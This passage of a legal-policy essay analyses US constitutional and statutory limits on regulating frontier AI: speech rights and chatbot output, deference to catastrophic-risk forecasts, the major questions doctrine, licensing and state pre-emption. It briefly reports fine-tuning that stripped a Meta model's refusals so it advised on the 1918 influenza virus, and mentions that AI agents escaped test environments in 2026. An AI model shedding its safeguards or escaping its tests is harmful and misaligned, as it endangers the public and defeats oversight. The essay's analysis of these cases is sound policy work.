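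His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, and the government refused him entry under a law barring advocates of world communism. Mandel had no First Amendment rights in Belgium, so the case depended on the academics' interest in hearing him. They lost because the Court required only a legitimate and genuine reason for keeping him out. If the same standard applied to AI outputs, preventing a chemical attack would easily meet it.

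Cass Sunstein, another law professor, objects that *Mandel* was about immigration, where courts give the government unusual freedom. Salib replies with two cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the government tried to deport a foreign union organiser living in the United States. The Court treated his words as protected speech and blocked the deportation, so immigration alone cannot explain why Mandel's hosts lost. *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) did not involve immigration. The Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face, since the prisoners had no right to such interviews and the prisons had a substantial reason for refusing them.

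This answer is reasonable but probably incomplete. Courts defer heavily to officials who run borders and prisons, and neither case concerned what an adult may read at home. *Lamont* did, and the reader won. In a footnote, Salib treats *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves to the government. The Court did worry that people would be afraid to ask for the material, but the right it protected was the reader's. A judge could therefore agree that nobody is speaking and still require the state to show more than a legitimate reason. A restriction on weapon designs would probably survive intermediate scrutiny anyway. The stricter standard would matter more for a broad ban on chemistry or virology.

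### What *Garcia* decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit in federal court in Florida over a teenager's suicide, the defendants asked the judge to dismiss Megan Garcia's claims, arguing that users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway refused on May 21, 2025. She let the company assert its users' rights, just as a court had earlier let a beer seller assert the rights of young male customers, but said the company still had to show that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining what made their words expressive, and she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

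Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she took the facts in the complaint as true and asked only whether they could support a claim. She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the point again with evidence. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the defence lawyers would read her words as an invitation to do so. A University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC, had urged her not to dismiss the case without a factual record, although it also argued that text without human intent is not speech. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE complained that her order presumed the output was not expressive, and asked for early guidance from an appeals court because first rulings on a new medium can set the pattern for decades.

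Her ruling on product liability supports the ordinary-regulation view more. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not so far as they arose from ideas in the conversations. Under this approach, a missing safeguard against weapon designs looks like a design defect. But she also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, and that could be said of almost any harmful text from a chatbot. If later courts adopted that reasoning, the exception for ideas would protect very little.

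The trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the case did not reach a verdict, so they may never have to decide whether to follow her. A filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Character.AI, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

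### The limits that remain for a product

Even if every court accepted that a model is a product, the state would still owe its maker fair procedure. A new medicine isn't speech, but the Food and Drug Administration must offer its maker a hearing before refusing to approve it, and the maker can then go to court. If the law entitled developers who met the standard to release their models, a regulator that refused every certificate application unread would have a due process problem as well as a First Amendment one. Due process also requires a law to be clear about what it forbids. A developer could fairly object to a rule against models that "help" with weapons if neither the statute nor the regulator defined how much help was too much.

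The separation of powers would also limit the government, because a ruling that a model is a product would not give any official the power to ban it. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market because Congress passed a statute requiring approval, and it has passed no such statute for AI models.

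## The case for asking less proof when the harm would be irreversible

If a court decides that a rule on AI models restricts speech, the state may have to prove that the danger is real, which is hard to do for a disaster that has never happened. Supporters of deference argue that the state should have to prove less as the feared harm becomes larger and harder to undo.

A judge reviewing such a rule can err in either direction. If she upholds it and the danger doesn't exist, developers lose money and the public goes without some useful software until the legislature repeals the rule. If she strikes it down and the danger is real, the harm depends on the disaster. The legislature can try again with better evidence after a chemical spill, but doing so after a pandemic that kills a billion people would not help those who died.

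Losing control of a published model is also irreversible, though on a smaller scale. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment on a language model that Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the refusals with about $200 of further training, and the altered model then gave step-by-step advice to a user who asked for the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. Meta could not take back the copies already downloaded. The three law professors admit that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. They still conclude that uncertainty about AI's harms and benefits favours precaution, with rules on the technology itself as well as on its uses.

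The argument for asking less proof when the harm would be irreversible is advice for legislators and regulators. A judge could accept it and still hold the state to the usual constitutional test, so anyone who wants courts to relax that test needs a further argument about rights and the role of judges.

### Rights that shrink as the threat grows

People who make that argument often say the Constitution is not a suicide pact. The phrase comes from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949). Arthur Terminiello, a suspended Catholic priest, had attacked Jews and Communists in a speech in an auditorium while a hostile crowd outside broke the windows. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for breach of the peace because the trial judge had let the jury convict him merely for stirring people to anger. Jackson warned that the majority's logic could "convert the constitutional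 Bill of Rights into a suicide pact".

The phrase has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Jackson wrote it in a dissent about a riot that had already started. A majority of the Court used the phrase in *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), but ruled against the government, which had tried to strip draft evaders of their citizenship without a trial.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, argued in *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), a book about terrorism, that a constitutional right should extend to the point where a little more liberty would reduce safety by more than the liberty was worth, and a little less would add too little safety to justify the loss. If the threat grows, the right shrinks. He had complained in *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his earlier book *Catastrophe* (2004), that lawyers might be making disasters more likely by exaggerating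 how much strong measures against terrorism harm civil liberties. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he was open to restricting what foreign students may study, and even to torture. Slate's *Risky Business* accepted that governments should weigh liberty against catastrophe, but objected that Posner gave no practical example of how his method would settle a question about terrorism.

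*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, explains how Posner judges whether a society spends enough to prevent a disaster. He divides the yearly spending by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right, so if the real probability is much higher, the society should probably spend more. Posner adapted this method from Judge Learned Hand's rule that a person is negligent if he skips a precaution costing less than the expected loss. Hand later proposed a similar formula for speech, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

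The method works best for asteroids. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the danger. Posner put the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, so spending so little made sense only if such an asteroid struck about once in 800 million years. Scientists estimated once in 250,000 years. Parson finds this argument for higher spending persuasive because scientists know the distribution of asteroid risks fairly well. Nobody has a comparable record of runaway AI systems, and Posner left superintelligent machines out of his main analysis because he thought they were decades away.

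Cass Sunstein's argument is more useful where the probability is unknown. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning they can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. A regulator might then reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

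Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges should defer to the executive in an emergency. They say that governments then have to trade liberty against security, and that the executive can act quickly and secretly on information that judges lack. They accept that officials make mistakes, but doubt that judges can tell which decisions are mistaken. Courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about public health outside wartime, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905).

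The argument fits some AI rules better than others. If officials learn that a model already on sale can disable power stations, a judge has good reason not to second-guess a brief suspension. But a licensing law that a legislature debated for a year is not an emergency measure, and the state has time to gather its evidence. Deferring to officials' expertise also makes little sense where they have none, and they may not know more than a court could learn. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, report that the American government and the European Union both struggle to hire AI experts, partly because companies can pay them many times a government salary.

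### What the numbers imply

A worked example shows the appeal of the expected-loss argument and the trouble with it, though none of the figures is an estimate of the real risk. Suppose a rule on frontier models costs $5 billion a year and the government values a life at $10 million. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, a loss of 8 billion × $10 million, or $8 × 10^16.

Because the cost of a precaution recurs every year, it has to be compared with the average loss per year. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. A moderately priced warning system would be worth the cost, but moving most people away from the coast probably would not be.

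Let *C* be the yearly cost of the rule, *L* the loss from one disaster, *r* the share of the risk that the rule removes and *p* the yearly probability of the disaster without the rule. The rule prevents an expected yearly loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it breaks even when *p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*) and pays for itself at any higher probability.

| Disaster | Loss | Share of risk removed | The $5 billion rule breaks even at |
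|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | $8 × 10^16 | All | A yearly probability of about 1 in 16 million |
| Human extinction | $8 × 10^16 | 1% | A yearly probability of about 1 in 160,000 |
| 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage | $1.5 billion | All | More than three disasters a year |

The event in the last row is about large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. If that were the only danger, the state would need to expect such a disaster every three or four months to justify the rule, and a court could check that forecast within a year. If the state cites extinction instead, a probability too small to measure is enough to justify the same rule.

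### The objection from tiny probabilities

A large enough stake can justify almost any rule at almost any probability. If the rule cost $5 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of American output, it would still be worth its cost at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 16,000. If the government also counted a trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the $5 billion rule would be worth its cost at a risk of about 1 in 2 billion. No experiment could show that the true risk is lower, so the developer could not win, and the burden of proof would have moved from the state to the person whose rights it restricts.

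Critics saw the problem as soon as Posner's *Catastrophe* appeared. In *Invading the Moon*, Healy (2004) repeated a joke by a blogger called the Medium Lobster, who multiplied the tiny chance that moon men would attack by the enormous cost of an attack, and concluded that the only rational policy was to annihilate the moon first. Healy added that Posner's book considers scenarios of just this kind, including superintelligent robots, and uses "pretty much this methodology".

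Posner's analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is a serious version of the same problem. Some physicists had considered whether its collisions could create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same substance, though most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely. Posner priced human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a probability of 1 in 10 million a year. These figures turned a project with a net benefit of $400 million into one with a net loss of $100 million. But Parson points out that the expected loss falls from $500 million to $10 million if the probability is instead 1 in 500 million a year, an upper limit calculated at the European laboratory CERN. Changing one input to another defensible value could therefore reverse the result, and a judge given these numbers would be deciding which physicists to believe.

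A developer can use the same multiplication to argue against a rule. Delay has its own risks, because a capable AI system might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If a rule raised the yearly chance of extinction from those causes by 1 in 16 million, that increase would cancel the benefit in the first row of the table. Winter and Bullock regard the argument from catastrophic harm as "theoretically sound" but doubt that it has obvious implications for AI, partly for this reason. They also expect research to continue in authoritarian states if democracies restrict it.

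Defenders of deference can reply that the probability isn't tiny, since some AI researchers put the risk of extinction far above 1 in 16 million. That answers the charge of absurdity, but these estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and the state would still have to persuade a court to rely on them.

They can also insist on evidence of *r*, the share of the risk that a rule removes. Parson notes that if no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero. A court could therefore accept that extinction is possible and still ask how the rule would help. One state's ban on publishing model weights might remove very little risk if developers can publish the same weights elsewhere. This is probably the most useful reply for judges, who have more practice at testing whether a measure works than at estimating the chance of extinction.

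Posner's method already gives less weight to very unlikely events, because he cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. The cut also has the strange result that Posner values the loss from human extinction at a fifth of the loss from an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people.

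In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein defends only weak versions of the precautionary principle, which hold that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. He cites the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that scientific uncertainty should not delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. He rejects stronger versions because regulation also creates risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both acting and doing nothing. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he adds that it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by steps that create another, such as a preventive war that increases terrorism. A regulator who followed Sunstein would have to consider a precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates, but she would still have to judge how remote a danger must be before she can ignore it.

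### *Korematsu* and powers that last

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court made a grave mistake by deferring to a forecast of disaster. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. A court convicted Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, for staying at home. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court accepted the army's judgment that it could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal. The army had no proven case of sabotage, and General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, had called that absence "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken".

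Jackson dissented in this case too. He admitted that judges could not easily assess military claims, but warned that a court which approved the order would leave a principle lying about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official who claimed an urgent need. In 1983 a federal judge set aside Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld intelligence reports from the courts that contradicted the army. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) that *Korematsu* had been gravely wrong from the start. In the same opinion, however, he deferred to the president's security reasons for banning travel from several countries, most with Muslim majorities.

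Delaying a company's product does far less harm than internment, but AI regulators could make the same mistake of treating a lack of evidence as evidence. An official could say that a model's good behaviour in every test conceals what it can do, and that may be true of some models. But the official should have to show some independent sign of concealment, because otherwise no test result could ever count in the developer's favour.

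Eric Posner and Vermeule reply that governments also make mistakes in normal times, and that a bad wartime decision does not show that bolder judges would do better on the whole. That is fair in general, but *Korematsu* is a weak example for their argument. The government already held reports that undercut its account. Judges would not have needed military expertise to demand the underlying evidence, and doing so might have exposed the weakness in the government's case.

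Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergencies that justified them. President Harry Truman declared a national emergency in 1950, during the Korean War, and it remained in force until 1978. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. Eric Posner and Vermeule doubt that emergencies steadily erode liberty, and point out that Americans' civil liberties have grown over the long run despite several wars. Even if they are right about the country as a whole, that trend does little for a company under an order that nobody lifts. An expiry date would help, because the government would need fresh evidence to renew the order. But it is harder to write one into an order based on extinction risk, since another year without a catastrophe hardly changes the estimate of a risk that was already 1 in 16 million.

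Sunstein's safeguards in *Laws of Fear* respond to cases like *Korematsu*. He wants courts to require that the legislature, and not only the executive, has authorised a restriction on liberty. He also wants closer review when the burden falls on an identifiable minority, because voters tolerate restrictions more easily when other people bear them. The demand for legislation applies fully to frontier developers, but the concern about minorities applies only weakly because, although developers are few, they have lobbyists and money.

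### Preparing to regulate

In an April 2026 essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, where they work, Winter and Bullock take the possibility of catastrophe seriously without asking courts to accept less proof. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that the government will have to oversee it in some way and that the necessary institutions will take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, a strategy they call radical optionality.

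The proposal is radical in its budget. Governments would spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and effort on preparation, on the reasoning that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could still be worth its cost many times over. This is the expected-loss argument again, but taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Courts rarely ask a legislature to prove that its spending is wise, so a government can spend money to guard against an unlikely harm without restricting anyone's speech. It could still waste a great deal, and money spent on AI evaluators is not available for vaccines.

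The two lawyers' proposals include reports to government, public disclosure, outside audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for weights and more expert staff. They reject the strict form of the precautionary principle, which would ban a technology until its maker proved it safe, because a ban might do more harm than the danger itself. They look more favorably on the European version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating.

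They also have a practical reason for waiting. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A court that deferred to California's forecast would have accepted a definition that was already out of date.

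Winter and Bullock differ most clearly from Eric Posner and Vermeule in their caution about emergency powers. They deliberately left out any proposal to widen powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They fear that a government could use control of AI to entrench itself. They think the Department of War appeared to be abusing emergency powers in 2026 to punish the AI company Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They concede that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, and say this problem can only be managed, better or worse, and not solved.

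The institute kept to this approach after several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. At an event in August, its managing director of US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called not for a ban but for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use their models internally, and a government able to respond before the next incident (LawAI, 2026).

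Even after preparation, a judge would still need a way to decide whether a government may stop a particular model. Winter and Bullock's suggestion of "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, would partly address this problem. A legislature could require a developer to withhold a model's weights if the model passes a defined test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The state would still have to justify the rule and the choice of test, but in a particular case the court could look at the test result and would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

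## The case that Congress must authorise strong controls

On the procedural view, a federal official needs authority from Congress to make a rule that stops a model after it fails a test, however grave the risk. A court that finds no such authority can strike the rule down without deciding whether the danger is real.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a steel strike would leave American soldiers short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The steelworkers then struck for more than seven weeks.

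Justice Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, joined the majority but also wrote separately. Later courts have relied on his opinion more than on the majority's. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president has his own powers plus everything Congress can give him, and a challenger will rarely win.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a zone of twilight, where the answer may depend on events.
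- If the president acts against the will of Congress, he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him and that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize private property and Truman had not followed them.

### From coal plants to tariffs

When no statute addresses a new problem, presidents and agencies usually argue that an old one covers it. The major questions doctrine limits such arguments. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. It had decided that this system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let an agency restructure the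 energy market.

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad words on purpose, so that expert agencies can respond to large problems nobody foresaw. AI fits her argument well, since no legislator in 1950 or 1970 could have mentioned frontier models. But broad words also let an agency claim powers that no legislator voted to give it.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court made old statutes even less useful by ending a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, depending in part, Mark and Scher note, on its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency over time. Congress can also expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion, in which case judges enforce the limits of that discretion.

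President Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the Act gives no power to impose tariffs. Its long list of powers does not mention duties, and the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

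Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Roberts rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from the doctrine, writing that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". With only three votes, that statement lacked a majority, but he pointed out that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when it stopped the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

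The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the tariff holding narrow but significant. The narrowness matters for AI because the 1977 Act lets a president "prohibit" transactions and act through "licenses", so an order licensing AI models would fit its text better than a tariff did. But the Act covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the threat must come mainly from abroad. A company training a model in Texas for American customers may fall outside the Act, unless having foreign shareholders counts as a foreign interest. The Act also exempts informational materials, which may include model weights.

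The major questions doctrine and the deference view can coexist. As the stakes rise, the doctrine requires clearer permission to act, while the deference view requires less proof of the danger. A judge could therefore accept thin evidence of a catastrophe from Congress and still reject a control backed by much better evidence if it was imposed by an agency that Congress never put in charge.

### A training licence under an old statute

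Suppose a president cites the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order the Commerce Department to license every training run above 10^26 operations. Mark and Scher examine the provisions he might use, which let him put government contracts ahead of private ones, forbid hoarding scarce materials, and let him collect information. They think that, on a generous reading, he might make cloud companies serve approved customers first or report large training runs. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, and a licence would restrict what companies may do with supplies they already have. Model weights also aren't scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them.

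President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and nobody had challenged his order by the time Trump revoked it. The order does little to support a licensing requirement, because the Act mentions collecting information, and a duty to report is a much smaller burden than a duty to ask permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would be an even weaker choice of regulator, because its founding statute lets it write standards but not enforce them.

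After *Loper Bright*, a judge would interpret the Defense Production Act for herself and would probably find that it does not let the president license AI. If she thought the text unclear, the major questions doctrine would count against him. Mark and Scher cite private investment in AI of more than $100 billion in 2024 as evidence of its economic significance. Without the Act, the president would have only his own constitutional powers. He would be in a slightly better position than Truman because he could say that Congress had never forbidden him to license AI. But the Constitution does not obviously let a president license domestic industry, and he would very likely lose, even with overwhelming evidence of danger.

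Agencies can do more where they already regulate the product. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft because of the AI in it, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a medical device for the same reason. But neither agency can stop a developer from training a general-purpose model.

### The same licence under a new statute

The major questions objection would disappear if Congress forbade training above the same threshold without a licence from a new agency, and required the agency to refuse any developer that lacks adequate safeguards against help with mass-casualty weapons. Mark and Scher say the statute need not list every measure, as long as those the agency adopts, such as restricting the release of weights, clearly fall within its authority. The objection would return if the law merely told the agency to "promote safe AI".

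Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency, so it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The Court applied that test leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The Court held, by six votes to three, that "sufficient" gave enough guidance because it set both a minimum and a maximum. The training licence would pass comfortably, because its statute names the danger and the ground for refusal. The Court also let a private company help run the fund, since the commission kept control of the decisions. An AI agency could use private evaluators if it decided the applications itself.

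The penalties need more care. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used in-house judges to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for misleading investors. The Court held that he had a right to a jury, because the charge resembled fraud and the fine was meant to punish. A developer accused of lying in its licence application could make nearly the same argument. The right to a jury is less clear for a developer fined for training without a licence, since the old common law had no close counterpart to that offence. In 1977 the Court let an agency impose workplace-safety fines without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. The cautious choice would be for Congress to make the agency sue in federal court for all its fines. The agency could still refuse licences itself, because a refusal is not a fine.

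Even with a clear statute, strong controls would have to survive any First Amendment challenge. The statute would only ensure that Congress, the right body to decide, had chosen to take that legal risk.

### Exempting the licence from ordinary rulemaking

Mark and Scher worry that the agency would act too slowly even with a clear statute. Before an agency issues a general rule, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. A White House office also reviews significant rules, both as drafts and in final form.

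| Step | Time, according to Mark and Scher |
|---|---|
| White House review of the draft | Up to 90 days |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days |
| Approval to collect information from companies | Up to 208 days |

The last figure may be too low, because the steps they list for that approval add up to 268 days once the budget office's 60-day review is included. They propose that Congress exempt AI licensing from all these requirements.

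Congress could lawfully waive rulemaking requirements such as public comment, because they come from statutes and an executive order, not from the Constitution. Agencies already skip public comment when they have "good cause", and Mark and Scher cite a survey that found agencies gave no advance notice for a third of federal rules. In 2004 an appeals court accepted a good-cause claim for a rule on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk, which was issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks.

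The proposal is still broader than the problem. An agency could refuse a dangerous model under existing criteria without waiting for public comment, because deciding one company's application is not making a general rule. The delay would matter only when the criteria needed changing, and criteria based on what a model can do should last longer than criteria based on computing power. Public comment also helps the agency by exposing mistakes while they are easy to fix. Courts strike down rules that an agency cannot support with evidence, and an agency accused of restricting speech would need the record that public comment creates more than most agencies do.

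A narrower exemption would probably be enough. Congress could let the agency change a technical threshold immediately and take comments afterwards, but the change would expire after a year unless the agency had answered them. The full exemption would save a few more months of staff time but would make the rules harder to defend in court. Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says on its page for Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) that the subject lies outside its team's expertise, and calls the work a starting point.

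### What the White House has done without a statute

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), relies on developers' cooperation. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

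Before the order, some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The final order says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. An agency with a licensing power from another statute would therefore keep it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The order's text is thus weaker than the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests when it says that the order "explicitly bars" mandatory licensing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar claim, California Insider reports. A future president could also revoke the order, so developers who want lasting protection from licensing need Congress as much as supporters of licensing do.

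On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it needed no statute, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

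### Washington against the states

State legislatures can regulate AI without permission from Congress, but Congress can displace their laws through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

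Trump then tried to pressure the states with his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. He told advisers to draft a statute displacing conflicting state laws, a step that would be unnecessary if the president could displace them himself.

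Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, says the president can't erase state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's on AI discrimination would give way where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC overstates the point, because an agency's valid regulations can override state law. But the agency needs authority from Congress to do that too, and the major questions doctrine limits officials who want less regulation as well as those who want more. If an old law against deceptive business practices cannot support a national AI licence, it is also a weak basis for overriding the states' AI laws.

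The task force can also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Under the dormant commerce clause doctrine, courts strike down some such laws even when Congress has not legislated. The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California's SB 53 treats local and outside developers alike, so a challenger would have trouble showing discrimination. A state licence for training done wholly in another state would be easier to attack, because it would control conduct outside the state, not just sales within it.

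Colorado offered an early test. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's discrimination law, and the Justice Department intervened, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled.

### Whether Congress can act in time

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law as of early December 2026. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November Trahan announced a rewrite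 that would let more protective state laws survive.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' earlier draft had limited pre-emption to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but his objection applies equally to a Congress that takes three years to pass a bill.

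Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and from January will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still lack the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate and the two-thirds majorities needed in both chambers to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

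Tobacco regulation shows how harmful such delay can be. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes under its old statute on drugs and devices. The Supreme Court accepted in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) that tobacco was perhaps the greatest single threat to the nation's health, but held that Congress had not given the agency that authority. Congress granted it in 2009, and smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans in each of the intervening years.

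Defenders of the procedural view can answer that Congress moves fast in a crisis. It passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933 and authorised military force within a week of the September 11 attacks. But in both cases Congress acted after the crisis had begun, when banks were failing or the towers had fallen. Acting that quickly after an AI model is released would do little good if nobody could recall the model.

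A better answer is to pass the emergency statute beforehand. Congress has done this for trade with a law that lets a president impose a temporary import surcharge, capped at 15% and 150 days. An AI statute could similarly let an agency halt a training run or a release for 60 days when a model passes a defined danger threshold, with any extension requiring a vote of Congress. The agency could then act quickly, using a definition of emergency that Congress had already set.

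The expiry date would matter more than the length of the halt. Under the 1977 emergency law, Congress can end an emergency over a president's objection only with enough votes to override his veto. If the halt expired automatically, the president would instead need Congress to vote to extend it. Congress might refuse to extend a halt that was needed, and supporters of the procedural view have to accept that risk. It is easier to accept for a danger that grows over months than for a model whose weights would be public the day the halt ended.

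## How much proof of danger courts demand before speech is restricted

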